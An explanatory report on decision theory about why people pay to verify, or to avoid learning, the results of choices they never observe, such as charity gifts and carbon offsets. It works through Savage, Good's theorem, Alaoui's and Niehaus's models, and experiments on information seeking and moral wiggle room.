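# Preference for verification and obfuscation in decisions whose outcomes cannot be observed

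## Choices whose results are never seen

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know the outcome. Its textbook cases are bets and insurance policies, where the uncertainty ends when the coin lands or the year passes without a fire. Many ordinary choices are not resolved this way. Someone who gives to a charity on another continent rarely finds out what the money did, and a company that pays to cut carbon emissions cannot observe how much carbon dioxide it kept out of the atmosphere.

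People who never see the results of their choices may care about more than those results. Some want proof that they achieved something, and will settle for a smaller achievement to get it. This is called a preference for verification. Others would rather no proof existed, which is called a preference for obfuscation. Both preferences are hard to reconcile with expected utility, the rule that most decision theorists treat as the standard of rational choice.

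### States, acts and consequences

Most of the vocabulary comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). A *state* is a full description of the facts the chooser is unsure of. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the chooser, and an *act* assigns a consequence to each state. The chooser can be a person, a family, a company or a nation. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is an act that yields a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is good and no omelet in the state where it is rotten.

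The economist Hendrik Rommeswinkel gives an example that suits unseen results better than the egg example. In *Preference for Verifiability* (2025), he describes a firm with a fixed budget for reducing emissions. It can pay for tree planting, buy renewable energy certificates, or make its own production more efficient. In state s, offsets of both kinds are plentiful, but buying energy certificates pushes other electricity users toward dirtier power. In state t, offsets are plentiful and buying certificates does not have this effect. In state w, offsets are scarce and expensive, so the budget buys few of them. (Rommeswinkel calls the third state u, but this report uses w because u stands for utility.) The entries are megatons of carbon dioxide avoided.

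| Act | s | t | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Certificates | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Efficiency | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The firm has to choose before it knows the state. Suppose it gives s a probability of 0.55, t a probability of 0.05 and w a probability of 0.40. These are its own degrees of confidence, since nobody publishes odds on such things. *Utility* is a number for how good a consequence is in the chooser's eyes, and to keep the arithmetic short, let the firm's utility equal the megatons avoided. The *expected utility* of an act is then the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state:

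- Trees: 0.55 × 70 + 0.05 × 70 + 0.40 × 10 = 46
- Certificates: 0.55 × 60 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.40 × 10 = 42
- Efficiency: 40 in every state, so 40

The firm plants trees. If it were nearly sure of t, it would buy certificates instead, and if it were nearly sure of w, it would work on efficiency.

The chooser need not have these numbers in mind. Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts meet a short list of conditions, then some probability P and some utility u reproduce those preferences. In Baccelli and Hartmann's statement of the result (*The Sure-Thing Principle*, 2023), the chooser ranks act f at least as high as act g exactly when f has at least as much expected utility. The best-known condition, which many writers call the sure-thing principle, is roughly that states in which two acts give the same result should not affect the choice between them. Because the theory is based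 on choices among acts, it leaves out anything that acts leave out.

Utility need not equal megatons, either. If the firm's utility were the square root of the megatons, so that each extra megaton counted for a little less than the one before, Efficiency would have an expected utility of 6.32 and Trees 6.28, and the firm would take the sure 40. This is ordinary risk aversion, which is consistent with expected utility. An outside observer who sees the firm pick Efficiency therefore cannot tell whether it dislikes gambling or wants a result it can vouch for.

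### Before the choice and after it

Before it chooses, the firm does not know whether the state is s, t or w. The probabilities measure this *ex ante* uncertainty, meaning uncertainty before the choice. How much of it remains afterwards depends on what the firm chose and what it later gets to see.

Suppose that by the end of the year the firm learns only whether offsets were plentiful. If it planted trees, it now knows whether its result was 70 megatons or 10. If it chose Efficiency, it knew the result all along. If it bought certificates in a plentiful market, it avoided either 60 megatons or 100, with 60 eleven times as likely. To tell s from t, it would have to know what other electricity users would have done had it bought nothing. Measuring the atmosphere doesn't help, because that shows only the total from all polluters. This uncertainty after the choice is called *ex post* uncertainty,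 and it remains however long the firm waits.

Standard theory represents uncertainty before a choice but not the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Savage's framework "makes no formal reference to time", and he saw no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequences in every state. Suppose the firm can plant trees in two ways. In one, an independent audit will later reveal the true state. In the other, the firm cancels the audit at no cost. Both have consequences of 70, 70 and 10 in the three states. By Savage's definition they are the same act, so the firm cannot prefer one to the other.

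The older version of expected utility, built by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for lotteries with known probabilities, has the same gap. As the economist Larbi Alaoui points out in *The value of useless information* (2012), it does not distinguish lotteries whose outcome the agent sees from lotteries whose outcome he never sees. Rommeswinkel similarly writes that most models implicitly assume that decision makers eventually observe the state and the consequence. "Assume" may be a little strong, because Savage's mathematics is the same whether or not the firm ever looks. For that reason, it is poorly suited to studying whether the firm wants to look.

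An obvious repair is to treat "avoided 70 megatons and knows it" and "avoided 70 megatons and does not know it" as separate consequences, since Savage let consequences include anything that might concern the person. The rows for the audited and unaudited trees would then differ, and the firm could prefer one to the other. But this only relabels the consequences until somebody explains who values the knowledge and how much.

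### What information is worth before a choice

Information that arrives in time to affect the choice is a different matter, and here expected utility gives a precise answer. Suppose the firm could learn the true state for free before spending anything. It would plant trees in s, buy certificates in t and work on efficiency in w. It does not yet know which of these it will end up doing, so the value of being about to learn is

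0.55 × 70 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.40 × 40 = 59.5.

Without the information, the firm gets 46, so learning the state is worth 13.5. The firm should be willing to give up any amount less than that to learn it.

Cruder information is usually worth less. If the firm could learn only whether offsets were plentiful, it would plant trees if they were and choose Efficiency if they weren't, for an expected value of 58. Telling s from t would add just 1.5, so nearly all the benefit comes from finding out about scarcity. The next two examples assume that s stays eleven times as likely as t. If a market forecast leaves the firm thinking that scarcity has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.7, each equally likely, trees are worth 64 in the first case and Efficiency 40 in the second, for an average of 52. A vaguer forecast that moves the probability only to 0.35 or 0.45 adds nothing. The firm would plant trees either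 way, because they remain the best act until the probability of scarcity reaches one half.

In none of these cases does free information lower the expected value, and this is a general theorem. It usually carries the name of the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a three-page note of 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof, and the firm's numbers show how it works. Multiply each entry in the table of acts by the probability of its state:

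| Act | s | t | w | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 38.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 46 |
| Certificates | 33 | 5 | 4 | 42 |
| Efficiency | 22 | 2 | 16 | 40 |

A firm that chooses blind must pick one row and take its sum, so the best it can do is 46. A firm that learns the state first can pick the largest number in each column: 38.5 + 5 + 16 = 59.5. Picking column by column can never do worse than sticking to one row, because the largest number in a column is at least as large as the number that any given row has there. In symbols, if f(j, k) is the contribution of act j when the evidence turns out to be k, then

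Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be, as with the vaguer forecast. Savage explained the intuition by noting that the person is free to ignore the observation.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence to probabilities based on less. The logician Janina Hosiasson had already published a version of Good's answer for repeated bets in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved, in a note published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation.

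In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision whenever the second amounts to the first with random noise added. The sharper of the two forecasts is a noisy version of learning whether offsets are plentiful, which is a coarse version of learning the state. So any firm that maximizes expected utility, whatever its options, would rank the three sources in the same order as the values 59.5, 58 and 52, or find some of them equally good.

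According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the theorem requires that the acts not affect which state is true, that the chooser carry out their plans, and that the probabilities meet technical conditions that hold automatically in a three-state example. In games against other people, the first condition can fail, and more information can then leave a player worse off. The guarantee also holds only on average. When the sharper forecast predicts scarcity, it is wrong three times in ten, and the firm then avoids 40 megatons instead of the 70 that trees would have avoided.

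### What information is worth afterwards

The information could instead arrive after the choice, when the firm has already paid for and planted its trees. An audit will then reveal the true state. With probability 0.6 the firm will learn that it avoided 70 megatons, and with probability 0.4 that it avoided 10. The average is 46 megatons, the same as without the audit.

This holds for any audit and any act. Once the firm has chosen, its payoffs come from one row of the table, and an audit only splits that row's expected payoff into parts with the same total. Good's inequality relies on a maximum inside the sum, meaning a separate choice for each piece of evidence, and the firm has no choice left to make. The same point can be shown geometrically. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2023) works with the chooser's best attainable expected payoff as a function of their beliefs. For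 the firm, if q is the probability of scarcity, this is 70 − 60q while trees are best and 40 once q passes 1/2. The graph bends upward at q = 1/2, so a forecast that spreads the firm's beliefs to both sides of that point raises the average from 46 to 52. Once the trees are planted, the expected payoff is 70 − 60q for every q, so the same forecast gives an expected payoff of 64 or 28, which average 46.

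Information that arrives after a decision and guides no later choice has zero value. A firm that maximizes expected utility would therefore pay neither to have the audit done nor to stop it.

The condition about later choices matters in practice. If the firm faces the same decision next year and the state carries over, this year's audit is worth up to 13.5 toward next year's budget. Savage treated a chain of decisions as the choice of a single plan, and in those terms information is after the fact only if nothing left in the plan depends on it. A firm might also want an audit to show to customers who will then buy more, in which case the table has left out the money the audit earns. Much of what looks like paying for useless proof may have an ordinary explanation of this sort.

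But the ordinary explanations do not seem to cover everything, and Savage himself was uneasy. He imagined a sick person, certain of already having the best medical care, who could find out whether the illness was mortal but chose not to, because knowing would make the rest of life an agony. He suggested that one can save the theory by saying the information was not free, since it does psychological harm, but admitted that this may seem forced. The difficulty disappears if people do not maximize expected utility. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, note that such people may like or dislike information whatever its use to them. This allows for the behavior but does not explain why, once the trees are planted and no further decision depends on the answer, anyone would pay to learn what they achieved or pay to make sure that nobody ever does.

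## Caring about what one will know

One possible answer is that people care about their own knowledge, whether or not anyone else is watching. An anonymous donor has nobody to impress or answer to, but may still be curious about the gift's effects or afraid to look into them. Several economists have built such feelings into decision theory, but disagree about how much of expected utility theory has to change.

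### Lotteries that are never resolved

Alaoui starts from lotteries with known probabilities and expands the set of possible prizes. A prize can be an outcome that the agent observes or another lottery whose result the agent never learns. Suppose a donation has an even chance of saving 100 people and otherwise saves nobody. The prize is either 100 or 0 lives saved if the donor will learn the result, and the even chance of saving 100 if the donor never will.

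Alaoui then applies the usual axioms to this larger set of prizes. The most important is independence, under which a preference between two lotteries survives when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. He adds an axiom of certainty: someone who is already sure of an outcome does not care whether they observe it. Together with independence among the unresolved lotteries themselves, these axioms yield two utility functions. The function u applies to outcomes that the agent sees, and v applies to unresolved lotteries. The agent uses v to find the sure outcome that seems exactly as good as the unresolved lottery f, and then values that sure outcome with u like any other. An unresolved lottery is therefore worth

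u(v⁻¹(E v(f))),

where E v(f) is the expected value of v under f.

For the gift, let u be the square root of the number of people saved and let v be the number itself. With a report, the gift is worth 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. Without one, the donor treats the gift as equivalent to saving 50 people for sure, which is worth √50, or about 7.07, so she prefers never to find out. Alaoui calls a person *doubt-prone* if they prefer never to learn how a given lottery turned out.

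The donor would accept half the chance of success in return for never learning the result. If she will hear nothing, a gift with probability p of saving 100 people is worth √(100p), which equals 5 when p is 0.25. If she will learn the result, the gift is worth 5 only when p is 0.5, since 0.5 × √100 = 5. Partial news bothers her less than a full report but more than no news. If a newsletter will move her estimate of success from 50% to either 90% or 10%, each equally likely, the gift is worth 0.5 × √90 + 0.5 × √10 ≈ 6.32, compared with √50 ≈ 7.07 if she hears nothing.

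The preference reverses if v is the fourth root, which is more concave than u, meaning that it bends more sharply. The unresolved gift is then equivalent to saving only 6.25 people for sure. It is worth 2.5, compared with 5 if the donor gets the report, so she wants the report. If u and v are the same function, the gift is worth 5 either way and she is indifferent, as in the standard theory. Whenever u is more concave than v, the agent is doubt-prone about every lottery.

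In a 2008 version of the paper, Alaoui calls the curvature of u "risk aversion" and the curvature of v "caution". The two can differ because someone who will never see the outcome runs no risk of discovering a bad one. On this account, a doubt-prone person is more risk-averse than cautious.

Alaoui's fuller model also allows for optimism. Suppose a donor can give a charity either 400 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing. If she will never see the result, she may prefer the gamble because she can hope that the charity received 1,000. She may like a third option even more, with equal chances of 1,000, 400 and nothing, because it seems less risky and hides the result just as well. Independence rules out this pattern because the third option is a mixture of the other two, so it cannot be better than both. To allow it, Alaoui drops independence for unresolved lotteries and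 lets the agent put extra weight on the chance of a better result. For example, let u and v both be the square root, and consider an even chance of saving 100 people. If the donor will learn the result, the gift is worth 5. If she won't, and she puts a weight of 0.6 on success, it is worth 6. Optimism can thus make someone doubt-prone even when u and v are identical.

The formula also accounts for what psychologists call self-handicapping, in which people hold back effort to keep some doubt about their own ability. In one of Alaoui's examples, a person may be talented or untalented, with even odds. If talented, they win 100 with a probability equal to their effort, which ranges from 0 to 1. If untalented, they win nothing. The person doesn't mind effort, so under standard theory they should exert it fully, for an expected 50. But with full effort, the outcome reveals whether they are talented.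 Suppose their utility from talent is a√t when they know the answer, where t is 1 for talent and 0 for its absence, and v is t. If a, the weight on self-image relative to money, is 500, the best effort is about 0.6. The person gives up roughly 20 of the expected 50 to remain in some doubt. Alaoui's explanation doesn't require self-deception, since the person updates their beliefs correctly throughout.

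### Why "never" is not a late "later"

In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a theory of preferences about when to receive news. Someone waiting for an exam result may want it today or may prefer to enjoy the holidays first, but will learn it eventually either way. Never learning an outcome may seem to fit such a theory as learning it very late, and Alaoui acknowledges that in a one-period setting his simplest formula is essentially theirs with a different interpretation.

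The difference appears when there are several dates. In the Kreps–Porteus theory, an early lottery leads to a later one, so its value depends on the value of the later one, and the utility functions nest inside one another. An unresolved lottery leads to nothing further, but the agent may value it differently depending on whether they receive it early or late. Even someone who is indifferent between early and late news, whom the Kreps–Porteus theory would treat as an ordinary expected utility maximizer, can care a great deal about whether the news comes late or never.

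This gives people a reason to destroy evidence. Suppose the donor has the report on her gift in a sealed envelope. Today v is the number of people saved, so never knowing is worth 7.07. But she expects to grow curious. Within a year v will be the fourth root of that number, and never knowing will be worth only 2.5. She will then open the envelope, which is worth 5. Shredding the report today secures the 7.07, so she would pay to do it. Alaoui's example is a man who pays to destroy a letter containing the result of his child's paternity test. Such a wish to commit oneself does not arise in the Kreps–Porteus theory.

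Alaoui's real-life example is Huntington's disease, an incurable illness that a child of an affected parent has a one-half chance of inheriting. Symptoms usually appear between the ages of 35 and 55. According to studies he cites, people are less willing to have an unborn child tested than to be tested themselves. People who take the test for themselves would have found out eventually, so they are choosing to know sooner. Parents may not live to see whether a child falls ill, so without the test they may never know. The two decisions also differ in other ways, since the prenatal procedure carries a small risk of miscarriage and parents may fear that others will treat the child differently. But the comparison does suggest that a preference for learning something sooner can differ from a preference for learning it at all.

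### Can the consequence include having seen it?

Alaoui argues in an appendix that treating known and unknown results as separate consequences does not repair the standard theory. Let p be the probability that the gift worked. If p is 1, the donor is certain of success with or without a report, so known success and unknown success must have the same utility. If p is 0, the same reasoning applies to failure. These utilities do not depend on p, so both equalities hold for every p, and the donor is always indifferent to the report.

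One cannot instead use a single consequence, "remains in doubt", with a fixed utility, because the utility of remaining in doubt should vary with p. As p approaches 1, remaining in doubt should become as good as knowing that the gift saved 100 people, and as p approaches 0, it should become as bad as knowing that the gift saved nobody.

The argument relies on the certainty axiom, which some people would reject. A donor may be quite sure that the village has its well and still want to see the photograph. The argument also leaves open a richer repair, in which the consequence includes the donor's degree of belief. Her outcome can be described as "a gift that, as far as she knows, had an even chance", which amounts to Alaoui's unresolved lottery. His simplest model keeps expected utility and applies it to prizes that include states of doubt. Only the fuller version, with optimism, departs from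 expected utility, and only for lotteries that the agent never sees resolved.

The approach is hard to apply because an outside observer has to know the odds and which lotteries will resolve. Rommeswinkel raises a similar objection to using two-stage models for carbon offsets, in which only the first stage would be observable, because the analyst would need data on what the firm believes afterwards. He wants instead to infer from the firm's choices what it expects to become known.

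### Good intentions

Alaoui's donor knows that the odds are even and keeps believing it. *A theory of good intentions* (Niehaus, 2020) considers an altruist who is less scrupulous about holding accurate beliefs. Niehaus asks why only 3% of donors say they have done any research comparing the effectiveness of charities, when Americans give about 2% of GDP each year. Perhaps research takes too much effort for a small gift, but Niehaus also explores the possibility that donors want to *believe* they did good and that research threatens this belief.

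In his model, the altruist may first receive some information, then decides what to give, then may receive feedback, and finally gets satisfaction from the gift. His payoff is his own material interest plus the benefit he thinks the recipient got. After giving, he believes in the best result that the evidence has not ruled out, and his satisfaction depends on that belief. Before giving, he accurately predicts what feedback he is likely to get, because this helps him avoid disappointment, so he is deluded only about things he will never observe.

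Niehaus illustrates the consequences with a choice between donating farm animals and donating bed nets. Suppose animals do 100 units of good with probability 0.1 and otherwise 20, while nets do 60 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 10. On average, animals do 28 units of good and nets do 55. An altruist who will get no feedback gives animals and believes that they did 100 units of good.

Now suppose an evaluation will reveal after the gift whether animals did 100 units of good. The altruist can no longer count on believing that they did, so his expected payoff from giving animals is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Nobody is evaluating nets, so he can go on believing that they do 60. He switches to nets, and his satisfaction falls from 100 to 60. Niehaus proves that, in general, more informative feedback never makes the altruist better off, and that he avoids all of it if he can. The recipients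 in the example gain from the feedback, because their expected benefit rises from 28 to 55.

Before making the gift, he wants to learn everything he will have to learn later, and nothing else. If the evaluation is going to come out anyway, he would like to read it first. He could then give animals in the one case in ten where they are worth 100 and nets otherwise, for a payoff of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. If he also learned the truth about nets beforehand, his payoff would drop to 60.4, because he could no longer assume that they work.

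More evidence does not always help the recipients either. Suppose nets do 60 units of good with probability only 0.1, and 15 on average. Without an evaluation, the altruist gives animals, which do 28 on average. If he learns before giving that animals will not do 100, he switches to nets and convinces himself that they do 60, although they do only 15 on average and animals would still do 20. The evaluation therefore lowers the average good done from 28 to 23.5.

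Evidence can also reduce giving. Suppose a charity is equally likely to do 1 or 3 units of good per dollar, and a donor gives $1 if he believes the lower figure, $2 if he expects 2 on average, and $3 if he believes the higher figure. Without information, an optimist who believes the higher figure gives $3 and does 6 units of good on average. If he learns the truth, he gives $1 or $3 and does 1 or 9 units, which average 5. A realist, whose beliefs are unbiased, gives $2 without information and does 4 units on average, but also does 5 if he learns the truth. The same information leads the realist to do more good and the optimist to do less. Niehaus suggests that this may be why people who know that a project doesn't work often hesitate to say so, and that they may be right that speaking up would reduce support for the whole field.

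A charity that wants to raise as much money as possible should leave alone the wishful beliefs that encourage giving and attack those that discourage it. Which beliefs these are depends on what moves the donor:

| What the donor cares about | Evidence that the charity works | Evidence that people need help |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's welfare | Withhold | Publish |
| The difference the gift makes | Withhold | Withhold |
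| Guilt about giving too little | Publish | Publish |

A donor who cares about the recipient's welfare would like to think that the recipient is already doing well, which is a reason to give less, so the charity gains by showing otherwise. A donor who wants to make a difference would like to think that the need is great and the charity effective, so the charity should leave both beliefs alone. A guilty donor hopes that the need is small and that help would be useless, so the charity should publish everything. These predictions always hold for feedback after the gift. For information given beforehand, they hold only if better forecasting does not generally tend to raise or lower donations.

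The advice for donors who care about the recipient's welfare fits charity advertising, which contains many pictures of hungry children and few figures on cost-effectiveness. This is weak evidence for the theory, though, because pictures are cheap, evaluations are expensive, and a charity whose programs don't work has a reason to stay quiet whatever its donors' psychology. The model also makes the altruist very credulous. He can believe in an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance as easily as in an even bet, so long as nobody has ruled it out. Niehaus presents this assumption as a simple way to limit self-deception. The model fits the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, in which many people declined free information about how their choice would affect a stranger, but it can't describe a donor who pays for a report out of curiosity. Alaoui's model can describe both.

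Niehaus's altruist maximizes expected utility if the outcomes are the pieces of feedback he may receive, and his payoff from each is the best belief consistent with it. His preference for animals over nets shows that he does not maximize expected utility if the outcomes are the good actually done.

### Knowledge and the sure-thing principle

Alaoui and Niehaus study consequences that the chooser may never see. In *Preference for Knowledge*, Rommeswinkel, Chang and Hsu (2023) instead study a chooser who sees the consequence and uses it to work out which state is true. Using a version of Savage's framework, they show that someone who values such knowledge must violate some of Savage's axioms, including the sure-thing principle.

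Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he decides to buy without waiting. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the story is a better illustration of dominance, the idea that an act which is better in every case is better overall, than of Savage's formal axiom. The axiom concerns two acts, f and g, that have the same consequences outside some event E. If f′ and g′ differ from f and g only in replacing those shared consequences with others, again the same for both acts, the axiom requires that the chooser prefer f to g exactly when they prefer f′ to g′.

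A gardener who likes to know what she is growing can break this rule. She has seeds of an unlabeled variety, which is equally likely to be X, Y or Z. She can plant them in sun or in shade, and only the weight of the harvest will ever give her evidence of the variety. In some years a pest halves the yield of variety Z in both sun and shade. She knows before planting whether this is such a year. The entries are in kilograms.

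| Act | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, no pest | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Shade, no pest | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Sun, pest | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Shade, pest | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Sun and shade always give the same yield for Z, so the sure-thing principle requires her to make the same choice with or without the pest. Suppose that knowing the exact variety is worth 3 kilograms to her, and that telling one variety apart from the other two is worth 1. Without the pest, planting in the sun yields 9 kilograms on average and always identifies the variety, for a total of 12. Planting in the shade yields 10 on average but cannot separate X from Y, for a total of 11, so she plants in the sun. With the pest, a harvest of 9 kilograms in the sun could come from X or Z, so in either place she can tell only one variety apart from the other two. Sun is now worth 6 + 1 = 7 and shade 7 + 1 = 8, so she plants in the shade. The pest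 changed only the yield of Z, which is the same in both places, but this removed the information that had made her prefer the sun.

Her preferences break another rule that looks hard to dispute, which is that improving an act's result in one state cannot make the act worse. If the yields in the sun were 17, 0 and 18, the act would be worth 11.67 + 3 = 14.67 to her. Changing the 17 to 18 raises the average yield to 12 but makes X and Z indistinguishable, so the act's value to her drops to 13.

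Rommeswinkel and colleagues prove a representation theorem for preferences of this kind. An act's value is its expected utility plus a number that depends on the *information partition* generated by its consequences, which is the way they divide the states into groups that the chooser cannot tell apart. In symbols,

U(f) = E u(f) + K(partition of f).

The gardener's K is 3 if every variety stands alone, 1 if two of them share a group, and 0 if all three do. Rommeswinkel and colleagues also characterize a special case in which K is the value of knowing minus the effort of processing the information. They measure that effort by Shannon entropy, the average amount of uncertainty the information removes. With three equally likely varieties, entropy is 1.58 bits for the full answer and 0.92 bits for a partial one. If processing each bit took the gardener effort equivalent to 1 kilogram, the full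 answer would be worth 1.42 kilograms to her and the partial one 0.08, and she would still change her choice when the pest came.

Part of K may reflect ordinary planning, if the gardener will use the answer to order next spring's seeds. If she is only curious, the question is whether her preference is irrational or rationality does not require the axiom. Rommeswinkel and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against the claim that rationality requires Savage's axioms.

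They are also the only ones of these authors to work with Savage's states and ordinary consequences and to give up his axioms. One could try to save the axioms by enriching the consequences, much as Alaoui enriches the prizes, but the theory would then require preferences about choices that nobody could ever face. "9 kilograms, and knows it is X" would be a different consequence from "9 kilograms, and cannot tell X from Z", so the pest would no longer change the two acts in the same way. But Savage's theory lets any consequence go with any state, so it would have to include an act that gives the gardener "9 kilograms, and knows it is X" in every state, including the one where she has planted Y. She could never be offered that act, because nobody can know that Y is X.

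## Evidence that people pay to find out, or not to

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments in which people can pay for information or refuse it. Few match the situation Alaoui and Niehaus had in mind, in which the chooser may never learn the result. Laboratory lotteries usually end within seconds or minutes, so participants choose only whether to learn the result sooner or later, and their choices are indirect evidence about results that stay hidden. Many other experiments offer the information before the choice, when it may be useful, which makes it hard to separate people's feelings about knowing from their plans for using the knowledge.

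### Paying for news that will come anyway

*Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would pay for news they could not use. Eighty staff and students of the University of Melbourne played a long series of small lotteries. Each lottery paid 20 cents or nothing, with even odds, and the computer settled the result in advance. While they waited for the result, participants watched five cards turn over one by one, which took about 18 seconds in the first experiment. They could choose a set in which a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards a loss, or one in which the colors meant nothing. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which participants paid only if they won.

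The 40 people in the first experiment picked the informative cards 44% of the time and gave up 2.9% of the money they could have won. They picked them well over half the time when the cards were free and less often as the price rose. Some still picked them when they cost 5 cents, which cut the expected payoff from 10 cents to 7.5. In a second experiment, 40 new people picked them 43% of the time and gave up 2.8%. They wanted the cards slightly more when the cards turned over faster.

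People will also accept effort or pain to get information. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, participants could exert extra physical effort to learn the result of a 10-cent lottery early. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants accepted even high levels of pain on nearly half the trials to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery right away. A firm that maximizes expected utility would give up nothing for this news, just as it would not pay for an audit of trees it has already planted.

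Bennett and colleagues suggest that people dislike prolonged uncertainty. A model with a penalty for time spent uncertain described 37 of the 40 people in the first experiment better than a model in which they cared only about money. But the researchers point out that a liking for information would lead to the same choices. The informative cards may also have been less boring to watch. To keep participants attentive, the experimenters sometimes showed a white X and charged them a dollar if they failed to press a key. People responded equally well with informative and uninformative cards, which makes boredom a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

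Questionnaires in the pain experiment suggested that anxiety might also predict who wanted to find out, particularly when the pain was mild. In *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, however, putting people under stress did not make them keener to know. A person's general tendency to worry may still matter more than brief stress in a laboratory.

A donor who never learns what her gift did should find this very unpleasant if she suffers from every moment of uncertainty, but would only miss a pleasure if she merely enjoys learning things. Her discomfort might also fade once she stopped thinking about the gift, whereas the Melbourne participants could not stop thinking about the outcome while they had to watch the screen.

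### Information about a choice already made

Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, tested whether people want useless information because they are about to make a decision. They hid $20 in one of two boxes, A or B, and asked 97 New York University students to pick one. The computer chose one of two urns with equal probability and used it to decide which box got the money. In one version, the first urn always put the money in box A, and the second put it there with probability 0.6. Box A was therefore the better choice whichever urn the computer used. Students had $4 to spend and could pay a fee to learn which urn it was.

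Each student answered 15 such questions with different odds and fees, and the experimenters carried out one chosen at random. The table shows how many students agreed to pay in the version just described.

| When the students could buy the information | $0.50 | $2 | $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing a box | 18 of 23 | 10 of 23 | 8 of 23 |
| Before choosing, but after stating which box they would pick for each urn | 11 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
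| After choosing a box | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Some of the 18 may have paid because they had not worked out that the information was useless. But when students first had to state which box they would pick for each urn, 11 of 21 still paid 50 cents, and all 11 had said they would pick A either way. Mere curiosity about the urn doesn't explain the results either, since students should have been just as curious after choosing.

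Eliaz and Schotter propose that people want to feel confident when they make a decision. In their model, someone who believes they have chosen the right box with probability θ gets θ plus a bonus that grows at an increasing rate as θ rises. Suppose the bonus is θ². Without information, θ is 0.8 and the chooser gets 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. With information, θ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.6, and the chooser gets 0.8 + 0.68 = 1.48 on average. The chooser will therefore pay a little for the information before deciding, but nothing afterward.

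In another experiment with 32 students and three urns, those who paid were more likely to ask whether the computer had used the worst urn than whether it had used the best one. Eliaz and Schotter take this to mean that people want to rule out bad news before committing.

The last row of the table doesn't fit well with the idea that people want information after the fact. One explanation is that the students were about to find out whether they had won. But in a follow-up, Eliaz and Schotter found that very few students would pay after learning their winnings, either. The information for sale was the odds they had faced, though, and a donor who doesn't care about the odds may still want to know whether the village got its well.

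Bennett and colleagues object that their own participants paid even though they had made no earlier decision to feel confident about. The two results may be compatible. The Melbourne participants had to wait, and when Eliaz and Schotter added a delay between the choice and the outcome, somewhat more students paid, though the increase was small enough to have occurred by chance.

### Refusing news about oneself

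Some people also refuse information outside the laboratory, where much more than 20 cents is at stake. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey, reports that few people at risk of Huntington's disease took the genetic test before they had symptoms, although it is highly accurate and costs little relative to the importance of the result. Those who had not taken it were optimistic about their health and made decisions about retirement and other matters as if they did not have the disease. People who knew they had it decided quite differently.

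In Oster and her coauthors' model of why people refuse the Huntington's test, people accept somewhat worse decisions in exchange for comforting beliefs. The altruist in Niehaus's model is similar, but he may be able to keep his belief forever, whereas people who refuse the test are mostly choosing to learn later.

Declining a herpes test can mean never finding out, because many carriers notice no symptoms. In *Fantasy and Dread* (2017), the economists Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff let participants pay to avoid a test for the virus. Only a minority paid, but participants were about three times as likely to avoid the test for HSV-2, the more feared type, as the one for HSV-1, which usually causes cold sores. Those who paid gave up money and information they could have used to protect a partner.

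In another of Ganguly and Tasoff's experiments, people could pay to learn the result of a lottery early, and they were more likely to pay when the prize was larger. This suggests that people seek out pleasant news and avoid unpleasant news, whether or not it is useful. The result fits the theory in *The demand for and avoidance of information* that people seek information about questions they like thinking about and avoid information about questions they don't. The theory can therefore explain why the same person might pay to hear about a lottery and pay not to hear about an infection. It also includes curiosity, defined as a desire to fill gaps in one's knowledge.

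### Not looking at what a choice does to someone else

A donor's result concerns another person. The best-known experiment on avoiding such results is one that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007 as *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. According to Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, it is arguably the most influential work on strategic ignorance in experimental economics. One participant chose between two actions, A and B, which determined the pay of both the chooser and an anonymous partner. There were two versions of the game:

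| Action | Conflicting interests: chooser / partner | Shared interests: chooser / partner |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

When the choosers knew that they were playing the game with conflicting interests, 14 of 19 took B, giving up a dollar so that the partner would get four dollars more. A second group of 32 knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but they could click a button to find out for free which one they were playing. Fourteen did not click, and 12 of them took A.

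Sixteen of the 32 were playing the game with conflicting interests, and only 6 of them chose B. The option of not looking had cut the share of fair choices from 74% to 37%. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, reprint a breakdown which implies that the 8 who did not look all took A, and that 6 of the 8 who looked took B.

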